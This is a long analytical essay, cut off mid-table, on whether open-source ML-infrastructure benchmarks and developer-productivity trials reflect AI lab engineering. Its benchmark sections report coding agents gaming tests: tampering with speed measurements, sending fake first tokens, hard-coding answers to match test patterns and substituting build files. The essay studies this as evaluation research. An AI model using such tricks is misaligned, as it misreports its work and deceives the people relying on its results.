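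Authorship seems to be better evidence of similar skills than of similar tasks. People who move between labs and open projects, as Sheng did, take their knowledge and habits with them. Finding out whether the tasks are similar would require comparing the code changes, regardless of who wrote them.

### Changes that agents write

A developer may no longer write most of the code in their commits. LMSYS's *Agent-Assisted SGLang Development* (July 2026) describes how SGLang's developers use coding agents. The developers write "skills", files that tell an agent how to do a job such as tracing a GPU crash, including what to measure and when to stop.

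To get large speedups, SGLang's developers run an agent in a loop. The agent first compares SGLang with other inference servers on a fixed workload. If SGLang is slower, the agent finds which operations take the most time, changes the code and measures again. In one version, Anthropic's Claude Code does this work and OpenAI's Codex reviews each round.

One merged change raised SGLang's throughput for a Qwen model on four H100 GPUs from 5.49 to 9.41 requests per second. It combined the step in which the GPUs add up their partial results with neighbouring work. Another change stopped two parts of the system from each tokenizing the same prompt, which cut the time to first token by 41% for 125,000-token prompts on an otherwise idle server. Speeding up a single kernel often speeds up the whole model by much less. One agent-assisted change doubled the speed of a group of kernels but made video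 generation only about 2% faster.

LMSYS also warns that agents can cheat on benchmarks. An agent might take shortcuts like those OpenAI forbids in KernelGen 1P, or allow lower-precision arithmetic in its own version but not in the baseline. The developers now fix the workload in advance and test that the answers are still correct. They consider review more important than before because agents produce many plausible but wrong changes. This is worrying given Bodkin and colleagues' finding that human review comments per line have fallen in leading open-source AI projects.

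LMSYS gives examples of agents' work on SGLang but doesn't report what share of the commits they wrote. Its account suggests that the share is growing, since three changes from one kernel-writing project had reached SGLang by late June 2026 and the developers are turning more of their routine work into skills. The share would be hard to measure because a commit usually carries the name of the person who ran the agent. Some coding tools add a line crediting the agent, but contributors can remove it, so counting these lines would give only a minimum.

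Benchmark builders usually treat the reference patch as the work of skilled human engineers. If an agent wrote the patch, a model that matches it has matched an earlier agent working with human guidance. That is weak evidence that the model is as good as an unaided engineer, and the builders can't use the patch to estimate how long a person would need for the same task.

The mix of tasks may also change. LMSYS finds agents most useful for work that follows a well-defined procedure. As agents do more of this work, it could make up a larger share of the public history, and benchmarks built from recent changes would then contain more of the tasks that agents already do well.

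Agent-written changes could still be good stand-ins for current lab work, since labs such as OpenAI also give a lot of their coding to agents. But these changes are a poor measure of human skill. Builders who need such a measure could ask contributors how they made each change, or pay engineers to attempt the same tasks without an agent.

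## How does maintaining an open framework differ from engineering inside a lab?

Open-source and lab engineers may write very similar kernels, but a lab engineer mostly has to satisfy colleagues, while an engineer on vLLM has to follow published rules, pass public review and consider strangers who use different machines.

These conditions matter to an AI agent only if the task includes them. For example, benchmark builders who grade patches with tests leave out the review, so a public task can be easier than the public work it came from.

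### Many machines or one known stack

PyTorch's developers built Linux versions of release 2.6 for NVIDIA, AMD and Intel GPUs and for Arm processors, so a contributor can easily break the software on a chip they don't own. A lab, by contrast, knows which machines its code will run on and can ignore the rest. For instance, DeepSeek's DeepInfer supports one model on two kinds of chip.

Support for many chips makes a public task somewhat harder, because the agent has more code to search and more cases to keep working. This matters less to an agent than to a maintainer, though, because a patch that fails on some GPUs can still pass if the graders run their tests on only one kind.

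Lab software can be harder for a different reason. The agent may never have seen anything like it. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in 2025 after just over a year, published an account of working there. Hasnain quotes its description of young infrastructure and an in-house reimplementation of TAO, Meta's system for storing social-network data. An agent would have to learn such a system from internal code and notes, much as it must with OpenAI's own chips. OpenAI keeps its code in a private monorepo. Lockwood says the company disclosed this in a video about testing models on data it knew was absent from their training. Unfamiliar code probably matters more to an agent than the number of chips, which would make the lab task harder overall.

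### Stable interfaces and silent faults

When the maintainers of an open framework change an interface, they can't repair all the programs that other people have built on the framework. vLLM's *Deprecation Policy* therefore sets out three stages for removing a feature, such as a command-line option. If the maintainers decide in version 0.9.0 to drop an option, it still works in that version, but users get a warning that names the version in which it will be removed. In 0.10.0 the option is off by default, and anyone who uses it without turning it back on gets an error. The maintainers delete it in 0.11.0.

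PyTorch's compatibility policy requires extra care with "silent" breakage, in which an old program still runs but gives different results. Suppose developers want to change the default value of a function's alpha setting from 1 to 2. A program that never sets alpha would keep running with the wrong value. The developers should first warn anyone who leaves alpha unset, then require a value so that old programs stop with an error, and only then introduce the new default. Users get four releases' notice in total.

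A lab team that controls all the code calling a function can rename it and update every caller in one commit. But internal interfaces can also become hard to change. Willison (2025) quotes French-Owen's warning that much of OpenAI's codebase had come to depend on the ideas of chat messages and conversations, and that ignoring those ideas was risky for engineers.

Compatibility rules make a public task harder if the graders test the old interface as well as the new one, but the agent can read the rules and run the existing tests to find out what it must preserve. The rules do not apply to much performance work, because PyTorch's policy does not restrict changes to the framework's internals.

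The policy also permits small numerical changes, which are harmless to most users. But if a lab's training loss shifts slightly after an upgrade, its engineers have to work out whether a permitted change or a real fault caused it.

Real faults of this kind can be very expensive because they raise no error. A repeated random seed, for example, made Hugging Face restart SmolLM3's training. French-Owen compares the largest training runs to giant distributed-systems engineering, with odd edge cases nobody expected. If one spoils a run, the lab loses all the computing time it spends before someone notices.

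Here public tasks are clearly easier, because the agent starts with a description of the fault and can often reproduce it in minutes. OpenAI's internal debugging test may include silent faults, but the company doesn't say how many of the 41 bugs were silent.

### What reviewers accept

vLLM's contribution rules require code to follow Google's style guides and pass a linter, a program that flags style errors and likely mistakes. Contributors must also supply tests and document any change that users will notice. For an architectural change of more than 500 lines, they should first open a public discussion of the design. An agent whose patch only has to pass tests can ignore most of this.

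Norms inside labs vary. French-Owen found no company-wide style guide at OpenAI, and describes a mix of libraries by Google veterans and throwaway notebooks by recent PhDs. Latent Space, a newsletter and podcast for AI engineers, describes an OpenAI team with a codebase of more than a million lines, none of them written by people or reviewed by them before merging.

At Anthropic, people still approve each pull request. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that 16% of pull requests received substantive review comments before the company introduced an automated reviewer, compared with 54% afterwards. People did not necessarily ignore the other 84%, since a good change may need no comments. But the automated reviewer flagged a one-line change that would have broken authentication for a production service, and the change's author said afterwards that they wouldn't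 have caught the problem. In a later passage quoted on the link blog skybrian, Anthropic estimated that automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

METR (2026) measured how much agents' scores fall when maintainers judge their patches. It recruited four active maintainers from scikit-learn (a library for conventional machine learning), Sphinx (which builds documentation) and pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers could accept a patch or request changes, and METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written it.

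METR also gave the maintainers 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a raw rate of 34% would get an adjusted rate of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The models' adjusted rates were on average 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores. The maintainers also looked at failed patches for 27 issues and found only one case where the tests had rejected a valid fix.

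Some of the rejected patches did not fix the reported problem or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. METR does not treat the result as a limit on what agents can do, because each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors can usually revise their work. However, METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which helped the agents. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so current agents may do considerably better.

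The work in the study also differs from ML infrastructure engineering. None of the three projects is a training framework or an inference server. The human patches changed about 17 lines on average, while Deng and colleagues selected changes of at least 1,000 lines for *InfraDev*. Reviewers can probably find more to object to in a larger change.

A lab would presumably also reject a patch that failed to fix the bug or broke something else. How much it cares about code quality probably depends on how long the code will be used. A researcher may accept a clumsy script for one experiment, but engineers who maintain a shared training library have much the same reasons to want readable code as scikit-learn's maintainers.

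In the passage on skybrian, Anthropic judges Claude's code partly by whether another engineer can understand it and build on it. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than their human colleagues' in late 2025 but had since become roughly as good. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that by May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's production codebase. This figure covers only merged code, so it can't be compared with METR's acceptance rates, which also count rejected patches.

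It is unknown whether review makes a public task harder or easier than its lab counterpart. A public task graded by tests is easier than getting a strict maintainer to accept the same change, but an internal evaluation that checks only whether the code works would be just as lenient.

### What people know but do not write down

A public issue gives an agent a written starting point, though often a poor one. In an analysis of coding benchmarks, OpenAI points out that people wrote these issues and pull requests to collaborate, often through long exchanges, so they aren't always self-contained tasks.

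Maintainers also rely on knowledge that isn't written down. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, asked open-source developers to list real work they wanted to do, and about half of the items had no formal issue in the project's repository. One developer complained that AI made edits in the wrong places. Another knew that a particular line had to stay because of an unusual backward-compatibility case, but found it very hard to give the model that kind of context.

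Labs probably depend even more on asking colleagues. OpenAI grew from 1,000 to 3,000 people during French-Owen's time there, so many of its engineers were new to the code. Traffic in OpenAI's support channel has fallen, which suggests that agents can now find some of the answers that people used to provide. But agents still need help with longer jobs. OpenAI reports that people intervened at least once in over half of the successful agent tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

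A task described in a clear public issue is easier than one described in a lab request that assumes unstated background. But an agent in a benchmark usually has nobody to correct it halfway through, which makes the public task harder. Nobody outside the labs can say which effect is larger.

### METR's trial of experienced developers

Becker and colleagues at METR studied how much AI tools speed up people who already know a project well. They recruited 16 developers with an average of five years' experience on their projects and paid them $150 an hour. Each developer listed tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. When allowed AI, developers could use any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

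The developers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours on average. Becker and colleagues counted the time needed to write each change and to revise it after review:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

After adjusting for task difficulty, Becker and colleagues found that tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder by the developers' own forecasts.

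The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After the trial, they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

Becker and colleagues found evidence that several conditions contributed to the slowdown. The projects were large and complex, the developers already knew them well, and the AI lacked their unwritten knowledge. The AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions and often had to clean up those they accepted. The slowdown was greater on the kinds of task developers knew best, though the samples were too small to be sure.

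METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial. The developers worked on more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Developers | Pay per hour | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | $150 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning | 10 | $50 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new | 47 | $50 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

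Both later intervals are consistent with no effect, but METR believes the true speedup was probably larger than measured. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, and the lower pay probably made refusals more common. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Others ran several agents at once and could not easily tell how much time they had spent on each task.

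Outside analysts can still use these data to study how speedups vary. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates speedups of between 5% and 25%, depending on the context. In its own progress report, METR (2026) concluded that newer models speed developers up, but that this kind of trial had become unreliable.

### The dispute over what the trial says about labs

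Sceptics have used the 2025 trial to question labs' reports of large productivity gains. The experienced developers in the trial believed they were faster when they were actually slower, and a lab's survey of its own staff could be wrong in the same way. This is a good argument against relying on surveys, even if the 19% slowdown was specific to those developers and tools.

The slowdown itself is much harder to apply to labs. An engineer who joined OpenAI last year knows its code less well than a five-year maintainer knows an open project, and Becker and colleagues' participants found AI more helpful with unfamiliar work. Engineers also have less cleaning up to do where nobody enforces a style guide. Averages can also mislead, because a lab might progress much faster even if AI greatly helped only a few of its researchers.

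Lab staff probably have more practice with agents too, but the trial gives little evidence on whether practice helps. Developers showed no clear improvement during their first 50 hours with Cursor. The one developer thought to have more than 50 hours of experience worked faster with AI. But a second developer later reported having understated their experience, and including that person's tasks reduced the estimated speedup for developers above 50 hours from about 25% to roughly zero.

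OpenAI's monorepo is also large and complex, and that similarity supports the sceptics. But the trial provides little evidence even about open ML infrastructure, because only 12 of its 246 tasks came from GPT-NeoX, a framework for training language models, or Hugging Face's Transformers. It also compared people working with and without AI, so it can't show whether a lab's tasks would be harder than public ones for an agent working alone.

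Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, uses Anthropic's own figures to reach a very different conclusion. The company reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so research output need not have risen eightfold. But if each line is as useful as before, every economic model Kwa tried implies that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with this conclusion.

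The weak point is the assumption that a line written with AI represents as much work as a line written without it. In the 2025 trial, developers wrote 47% more code for the same amount of forecast work when they could use AI, even though they took longer to finish. The difference in code could easily have been chance, and it is small beside an eightfold increase, but it is a reason to doubt the assumption. Anthropic's figure is more relevant to labs in 2026 than a trial of early-2025 tools on open projects. It makes a substantial speedup likely, but it can't establish that output has doubled.

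## How are inference-server speedups turned into graded tasks?

The amount of code an engineer merges is a poor measure of useful work. The speed of an inference server is easier to measure, because anyone with the right GPU can time the server before and after a change. Shetty and colleagues built *GSO* on this idea, and Nangia and colleagues adapted it to vLLM and SGLang in *ISO-Bench*, published in February 2026. Nangia and colleagues also had to deal with the possibility that a fast server gives wrong answers, which timing alone doesn't detect.

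### From 23,655 commits to 54 tasks

Nangia and colleagues searched the full history of both repositories for ten performance-related terms, such as "speed", "latency" and "cache". They kept only commits that changed fewer than ten files, because they had found that larger commits were usually system-wide changes. GPT-5-mini, a small language model, then classified each remaining commit as a real optimisation of GPU inference or something else, such as a bug fix. The researchers manually reviewed the commits that passed.

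| Commits remaining | vLLM | SGLang |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 15,234 | 8,421 |
| After the keyword search | 892 | 547 |
| After the file limit | 341 | 312 |
| After GPT-5-mini's classification | 186 | 201 |
| After manual review | 39 | 15 |

In the manual review, they read each pull request's discussion to find the model, the benchmark command and the speedup its author reported. They also wrote the bottleneck description given to the agent. They dropped changes that needed several GPUs, were very old, or lacked suitable Docker images (packages containing the software that a particular version needs to run). The 39-to-15 split therefore depends partly on which old versions still run, and is a poor measure of how much optimisation work each project gets.

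The file limit removed 62% of the vLLM commits that the keyword search found. A redesign of a server's scheduler or memory management usually affects many files, so *ISO-Bench* contains few such redesigns. Some of a lab's most valuable speedups probably come from them.

The agent gets one H100 GPU and two hours for each task. It can run tests and measure speed as often as time allows. Its instructions are to keep the server's outputs identical and not to tune the code for particular inputs.

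### Measuring a patch against the human one

Nangia and colleagues run the benchmark from the original pull request on both the agent's patch and the human one. If the benchmark sends requests to a running server, they compare time to first token (TTFT):

change in TTFT (%) = (human TTFT − agent TTFT) / human TTFT × 100

If the benchmark doesn't measure TTFT, they compare throughput:

change in throughput (%) = (agent throughput − human throughput) / human throughput × 100

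In both formulas, a positive number means the agent did better than the human engineers. To allow for noise, the researchers treat anything within 5% of the human result as "similar". They label a result "beats" if it is more than 5% better, "worse" if it is more than 5% worse, and "failed" if the agent's patch makes the benchmark crash.

Suppose the original server takes 200 milliseconds to produce its first token and the human patch cuts this to 160. An agent that cuts it to 166 scores −3.75%, which counts as similar. An agent that cuts it to 170 scores −6.25%, which counts as worse, even though it removed 30 milliseconds and the human patch removed 40. The formula doesn't include the original 200 milliseconds, so "worse" can mean either that an agent achieved most of the available speedup or that it made the server slower than before.

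The band causes the opposite problem when the human speedup is small. If the human patch cuts TTFT from 200 to only 192 milliseconds, an agent that changes nothing scores −4.2% and counts as similar.

*GSO* and a similar benchmark, *SWE-fficiency*, also compare agents with human engineers, but *PerfAgent* (2026) describes a continuous score for them:

speedup ratio = agent's speedup over the original code / human speedup over the original code

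The agent that reached 170 milliseconds made the server 1.18 times as fast, and the human engineers made it 1.25 times as fast, so the ratio is 0.94. An agent that did nothing would get 0.8. The ratio at least distinguishes these two agents, while *ISO-Bench* would grade both as worse. Either method works only if the human speedup reappears on the grader's machine. Other researchers have checked this for *GSO*, *SWE-fficiency* and a third benchmark, *SWE-Perf*.

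TTFT also measures only part of a server's performance. A server can often start new answers sooner by delaying those already in progress. Because *ISO-Bench* grades its server tasks on TTFT alone, an agent could make this change and still get full marks for speed. The workload also favours the human patch, since the patch's author presumably chose a benchmark that showed the improvement clearly.

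### Four possible outcomes

An agent might also speed up the server without touching the bottleneck it was asked to fix. Nangia and colleagues therefore used another language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, to compare each agent's patch with the human one. The model classifies the agent's patch by whether it changes the same code as the human patch, related code in the same part of the program, unrelated code, or nothing that affects performance. Same or related code counts as the right target. This classification and the measured speed together give four possible outcomes.

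| | Similar to the human patch, or beats it | Worse, or failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Right target** | True success | Good intent, bad execution |
| **Wrong target** | Lucky win | Complete failure |

One true success came from a vLLM task about attention. The old code rearranged its inputs inside a custom operation, which wasted CPU time on every step. The agent moved this work outside the operation, as the human engineers had done, and throughput rose by 21%. The patch contains a comment signed "woosuk", the first name of one of vLLM's creators, so the model may have been recalling the merged change.

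"Bad execution" includes both broken code and working patches that perform more than 5% worse than the human one. In the example above, the agent that reached 170 milliseconds would be in this group.

### Agents that swap places between vLLM and SGLang

Nangia and colleagues tested four combinations of model and agent scaffold: Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code, GPT-5 in Codex CLI, and each model in a modified version of TRAE-Agent, an open-source scaffold from ByteDance. The last column of the table combines the two repositories.

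| Agent | True successes, vLLM (39 tasks) | True successes, SGLang (15 tasks) | Both (54 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 18 (46.2%) | 4 (26.7%) | 22 (40.7%) |
| TRAE, Sonnet 4.5 | 11 (28.2%) | 12 (80.0%) | 23 (42.6%) |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5 | 8 (20.5%) | 12 (80.0%) | 20 (37.0%) |
| TRAE, GPT-5 | 7 (17.9%) | 13 (86.7%) | 20 (37.0%) |

The totals range from 37% to 43%, a difference of three tasks. With only 54 tasks, each total has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so the totals are no reason to prefer one agent over another.

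In the separate columns, Claude Code did best on vLLM and worst on SGLang, while TRAE with GPT-5 did the reverse. The gap between 4 and 13 successes on the same 15 tasks is hard to attribute to chance, even though the table counts only one result per agent on each task.

The overall ranking also depends on how many tasks each repository supplied. If the two repositories were weighted equally, Claude Code would average 36% and the other three agents between 50% and 54%, so Claude Code would fall from second place to last. A lab's private server is a third codebase, and I can't tell from these results whether agents would rank there as they do on vLLM or on SGLang.

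Nangia and colleagues link the reversal to the agents' different approaches. Claude Code tended to find its own solution or implement part of the human one, which worked on vLLM but not on SGLang. The other three agents more often took the human engineers' approach, which worked only on SGLang. This doesn't really explain the reversal, because it leaves open why the human approach was so much easier to reproduce in SGLang.

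The scaffold affects the results. Claude Code and TRAE both ran Sonnet 4.5, but Claude Code had seven more successes than TRAE on vLLM and eight fewer on SGLang.

On vLLM, the most common outcome for three of the four agents was "good intent, bad execution". TRAE with GPT-5 changed the right code in 34 of 39 tasks but had only seven true successes. One agent had to replace a slow text search with simpler string operations. It chose the right method but made elementary Python mistakes, such as writing "none" for "None", and the code didn't run.

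Nangia and colleagues conclude that agents' main weakness is carrying out a fix, not understanding the problem. But the task description identifies the bottleneck to address, which weakens the evidence that agents understand the problem.

They also tried three open-weight models in TRAE, and none produced a working optimisation. MiniMax-M2.1 wrote 2,412 times that it needed to use its tools, but never used one. GLM-4.7 edited the code successfully but then failed to end the task. These failures are better evidence of whether a model can operate a particular scaffold than of whether it can optimise a server.

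All these results are for models from 2025, and Nangia and colleagues' project page lists no newer models. Current agents would probably do much better, but the scoring problems don't depend on which models the researchers tested.

### How a broken server can pass a speed test

TTFT and throughput measure only how quickly tokens arrive, not their content, so Nangia and colleagues also tested the accuracy of every patch whose speed was similar to or better than the human patch's. They used the LM Evaluation Harness to run the evaluation questions named in the original pull request on the patched server, and compared its accuracy with the unpatched server's.

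The clearest failure involved Bamba-9B, a language model that uses Mamba layers, an alternative to attention. TRAE with Sonnet 4.5 had to speed up vLLM's code for these layers, and its patch was as fast as the human one. But with the patch, the model's share of correct answers on the accuracy test fell from 32% to 0%.

The code expands several arrays of numbers to matching shapes before the layers combine them. In the original code, a value of −1 meant "leave this dimension as it is". The agent replaced the −1 with a fixed number, the count of attention-like "heads" that each GPU handles. Where an array had a different size, the shapes no longer matched properly and the calculation produced meaningless results.

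Nangia and colleagues discuss this case as an example of reward hacking, in which an agent meets a target by a shortcut that defeats the target's purpose. But the agent seems to have broken the code by accident while trying to tidy it up. A benchmark that measured only speed would have counted the patch as a success whether or not the agent meant to cheat.

The judge had flagged the same patch for changing code unrelated to the bottleneck. The judge can't replace the accuracy test, though, because an agent can just as easily introduce a mistake while editing the right code. But accuracy tests allow a small tolerance, so a patch that damages only a few unusual requests could still pass.

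### Does the judge reject good alternatives?

One objection to comparing patches with the human solution is that software often has several good fixes. Suppose the human engineers sped up the attention code and an agent got the same gain by improving the scheduler. If the answers remain correct, users benefit equally, but *ISO-Bench* would still record a lucky win and not count it as a true success.

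The rules limit this problem because an agent can use a completely different method and still get a true success, provided it works on the same or related code. The judge also records whether the method was similar to the human one, a valid alternative, partial or ineffective, but this label does not affect which of the four outcomes a patch gets. Claude Code had the most true successes on vLLM but rarely copied the human method.

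Lucky wins were also uncommon, with 15 in 216 attempts. But Claude Code had seven of them, Codex CLI five, TRAE with Sonnet 4.5 two and TRAE with GPT-5 one. If every lucky win counted as a success, Claude Code's total would rise from 41% to 54%, well ahead of the next best at 46%, so the judge changes which agent appears to be best.

Counting them all would be too generous, because Bamba-9B was one of them. The best solution would be to count any patch that is fast, gives correct answers and speeds up workloads other than the one in the benchmark, wherever the agent made the change. A separate score could show whether the agent fixed the bottleneck it was given. A lab might want that score too, since an engineer who asks for a scheduler fix may not welcome changes elsewhere.

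Nobody has checked this judge against human reviewers. Language-model judges can favour longer answers, and misleading comments in the code can influence them. They also tend to prefer their own work, though this matters less here because Gemini judged patches by Claude and GPT-5. A few tasks decide the ranking, so even a modest error rate could change it.

The hardware is another limit. Nangia and colleagues ran everything on a single NVIDIA H100, so no task involves splitting a model across GPUs, which is routine for anyone serving a large model.

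### Giving the agent a whole server to build

Some newer benchmarks have agents find their own speedups instead of using merged commits. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) tested 16 agents on speeding up 32 CPU programs taken from scientific applications and supercomputing competitions. *InferenceBench* (2026) applies a similar idea to inference servers. The agent gets the model Mistral-7B-Instruct, one H100 and two hours, but no starting code. By the end it must have a working server that accepts requests in OpenAI's standard format and is as fast as possible. The agent may use vLLM, SGLang or any other engine, store the model's numbers at lower precision, or write its own kernels.

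There are four scenarios:

- Long prompts of about 8,000 tokens, scored on TTFT.
- Long answers of about 8,000 tokens, scored on the average time for each token after the first.
- Up to 64 requests at once, scored on requests completed per second.
- A mixed workload, scored on a combination of all three measures.

The score in each scenario is the speedup over a simple PyTorch server. The overall score is the geometric mean of the four speedups, which keeps the very large gains possible with many simultaneous requests from dominating the overall score.

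A server must also pass two checks. It must keep at least 95% of the baseline's accuracy on 500 multiple-choice questions, and an AI judge must find no cheating, such as returning prewritten answers, in the agent's work. Any run that fails a check, or ends without a working server, counts as a speedup of 1.

The developers tested this judge more thoroughly than Nangia and colleagues tested theirs. A person reviewed 50 runs and found that the judge had missed one violation and flagged none falsely. A second model also judged every run and mostly agreed with the first.

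In April 2026, they ran 15 agents three times in each scenario. For comparison, they measured popular engines with default settings and tried automated search, in which a program spends two hours testing different vLLM settings. The simplest search picks settings at random, while another, SMAC, uses earlier results to decide what to try next.

| Method | Long prompts | Long answers | Many requests | Mixed | Overall |
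|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMAC search | 4.37× | 15.23× | 46.70× | 5.69× | 11.53× |
| Random search | 4.21× | 11.34× | 41.81× | 5.42× | 10.20× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.47× | 12.03× | 33.93× | 3.01× | 8.08× |
| GLM-5 | 3.44× | 4.45× | 26.36× | 3.66× | 6.20× |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.06× | 2.59× | 19.11× | 2.08× | 4.22× |
| vLLM, default settings | 1.25× | 2.25× | 48.69× | 1.96× | 4.05× |
| SGLang, default settings | 1.22× | 1.77× | 51.12× | 2.14× | 3.92× |
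| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.07× | 1.00× | 19.02× | 1.27× | 2.25× |

Seven of the 15 agents beat every engine's default settings overall, but none beat random search. With many simultaneous requests, every agent's average was below the vLLM and SGLang defaults. That workload is difficult to tune because memory, batching and the timing of requests all affect one another. Even SMAC's average was slightly below vLLM's default on this workload.

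### Why random search beat the agents

The agents usually named optimizations worth trying, mentioning lower-precision arithmetic in 96% of runs and splitting long prompts into chunks in 97%, but they rarely tested these ideas systematically. They chose vLLM in 169 of 180 runs, and in the median run they tried only one set of non-default settings in two hours. They spent much of the remaining time repairing the server or measuring it again.

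The agents also lost good results, and only 117 runs ended with a server that passed both checks. Scoring each run on the best valid server it had at any point would raise Claude Opus 4.6's overall speedup from 3.89 to 7.77. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would still lead the agents at 9.44 but remain below random search.

The comparison somewhat favored the search programs. People had already chosen an engine for them and listed the settings worth varying, and the researchers scored them on a configuration that passed the checks. Agents had to set up everything themselves, and they lost the whole run if it crashed at the end. Still, the settings came from vLLM's public documentation, which the agents could read.

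More time did not help much. Claude Opus 4.5 reached an overall speedup of 3.37 with two hours and 3.24 with eight, partly because longer runs more often ended in a broken or disqualified server. Better instructions helped some agents a lot. When the developers told Claude Opus 4.7 to change one thing at a time, record each result and save the last 15 minutes for checking, its speedup rose from 2.25 to 8.61, higher than any agent achieved with the standard prompt. With the same instructions, GPT-5.4's speedup rose only from 5.08 to 5.51. Low scores with the standard prompt are therefore poor evidence of what a lab could get from the same models, since its engineers would presumably give their agents a procedure that worked.

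Newer models had not changed the picture by mid-2026. In June, Yeon (2026), one of the developers, announced ten more entries, including Claude Fable 5, and new scores for some of the old ones. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, ranked Fable 5 first among 22 models that month, with a speedup of 8.74. That is still below the 10.20 for random search, though the two figures may not be strictly comparable because of the rescoring.

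Search can only adjust existing settings, so it could not have produced the attention change in *ISO-Bench*, and it would not help a lab whose server lacked a needed feature. *InferenceBench* is a better stand-in for setting up and tuning a server than for developing one, and even for setup and tuning, it uses only a small model on a single GPU.

### Cheating and legitimate specialisation

The judge in *InferenceBench* disqualified 11 of the 180 runs. In one, GPT-5.3 Codex submitted a server that appeared to generate 118 million tokens a second, a physically absurd speed for the served model on one GPU. The agent had interfered with the speed measurement. The server still passed the accuracy check, with 122 correct answers out of 500 when it needed 121.6. Other agents sent a fake first token to reduce the measured time to first token (TTFT). An accuracy test like the one that caught the Bamba-9B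 patch would miss such tricks, because the model's answers can remain correct.

Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined such shortcuts in more detail in *PERFOPT-Bench*. Its 12 tasks involve speeding up C programs on a CPU, which is further from inference servers, but the cheating problem is much the same. They had a language model adapt open-source code and add bottlenecks, then tested seven combinations of model and scaffold. Some of the first results were implausibly good, so they read through what the agents had done.

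Several agents worked out how the benchmark tested their programs and rewrote them to suit the test. Some programs produced the expected answers without doing the calculation. In another case, an agent substituted a file created during the build, which gave an apparent speedup of 110x. The largest speedup in the audit was 492.8x. Cui and colleagues discarded the build-file result and reran the other suspicious cases under stricter rules, and none then exceeded 13.1x.

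The new rules illustrate the tricks involved. One requires a dictionary lookup to return a value that the program actually stored. If a test always stores values that follow a pattern, such as twice the key, an agent can skip the storage and calculate each value from its key. The lookups in the test will all return correct answers, but the dictionary won't work for values that don't follow the pattern.

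Cui and colleagues found these shortcuts most often with GPT-5.5, and once with Kimi K2.6. They found none in the runs they examined from GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They don't treat these counts as measured rates, because one expert reviewed only the suspicious cases, and a model that searches harder for speedups may also find more loopholes.

Some specialisation is good engineering. Programmers often measure how people use their software and optimise it for the most common cases. Cui and colleagues distinguish good specialisation from bad by whether the speedup survives when someone replaces the benchmark's data with different data of the same kind. A dictionary that calculates its values from a pattern would fail once the pattern changed.

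This test is harder to apply to a lab's server. DeepSeek could reasonably want a patch that helped only the model DeepInfer serves, while vLLM's maintainers might reject a patch that narrow. To represent lab work, benchmark builders would have to specify the models, chips and traffic the server is for, then test the patched server on new requests from that workload.

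## Why are many tasks from ML frameworks hard to run again?

To time a patch to an inference server, a grader must first get the old version running. A version from 2024 may need a particular GPU, a compatible driver and libraries from that year. Some changes make a difference only when the server runs on several GPUs at once, and some calculations give slightly different numbers each time. Benchmark builders usually drop tasks they can't run reliably, so these obstacles also affect which kinds of work the benchmarks cover.

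### Failures that start outside the code

A GPU program relies on several layers of software. The driver lets the operating system control the GPU, and CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for GPU programs, works through the driver. PyTorch's developers compile each release for particular versions of CUDA, and a kernel library may need a newer CUDA version.

*An Empirical Study of Issues in GPU Kernel Libraries for LLM Systems* (Gao, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes a user whose call to FlashAttention failed even though the machine had CUDA 11.6. The installed copy of PyTorch was built for CUDA 11.3, which was too old for FlashAttention. The same input worked after the user installed a matching build of PyTorch.

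Gao and colleagues analysed 300 closed issue reports from seven kernel libraries. About 52% described a failure to install, load or build the software. The researchers traced a third of the issues to incompatible hardware or software, and another 27% to compilers and build settings. Newer software can't solve all of these, as when one user's V100 GPU lacked the circuits that an 8-bit multiplication kernel needed. Unexplained failures are probably more common than the sample suggests, because the researchers replaced any report whose cause was unclear.

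Other researchers have counted similar problems elsewhere. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2025) classifies bugs in vLLM and four other engines. *A Comprehensive Study of Bugs in Modern Distributed Deep Learning Systems* (Ma, Zhan et al., 2025) covers issues in the training frameworks DeepSpeed, Megatron-LM and Colossal-AI. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) covers failures reported by users of open models, and *Understanding LLM-Centric Challenges for Deep Learning Frameworks* (2025) covers issues in general frameworks. *The Foundation Cracks* (Jiang, Zhang et al., 2025) instead starts from merged bug fixes in Transformers and vLLM.

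| Material | Problem counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 300 issues in kernel libraries | Incompatible hardware or software | 33% |
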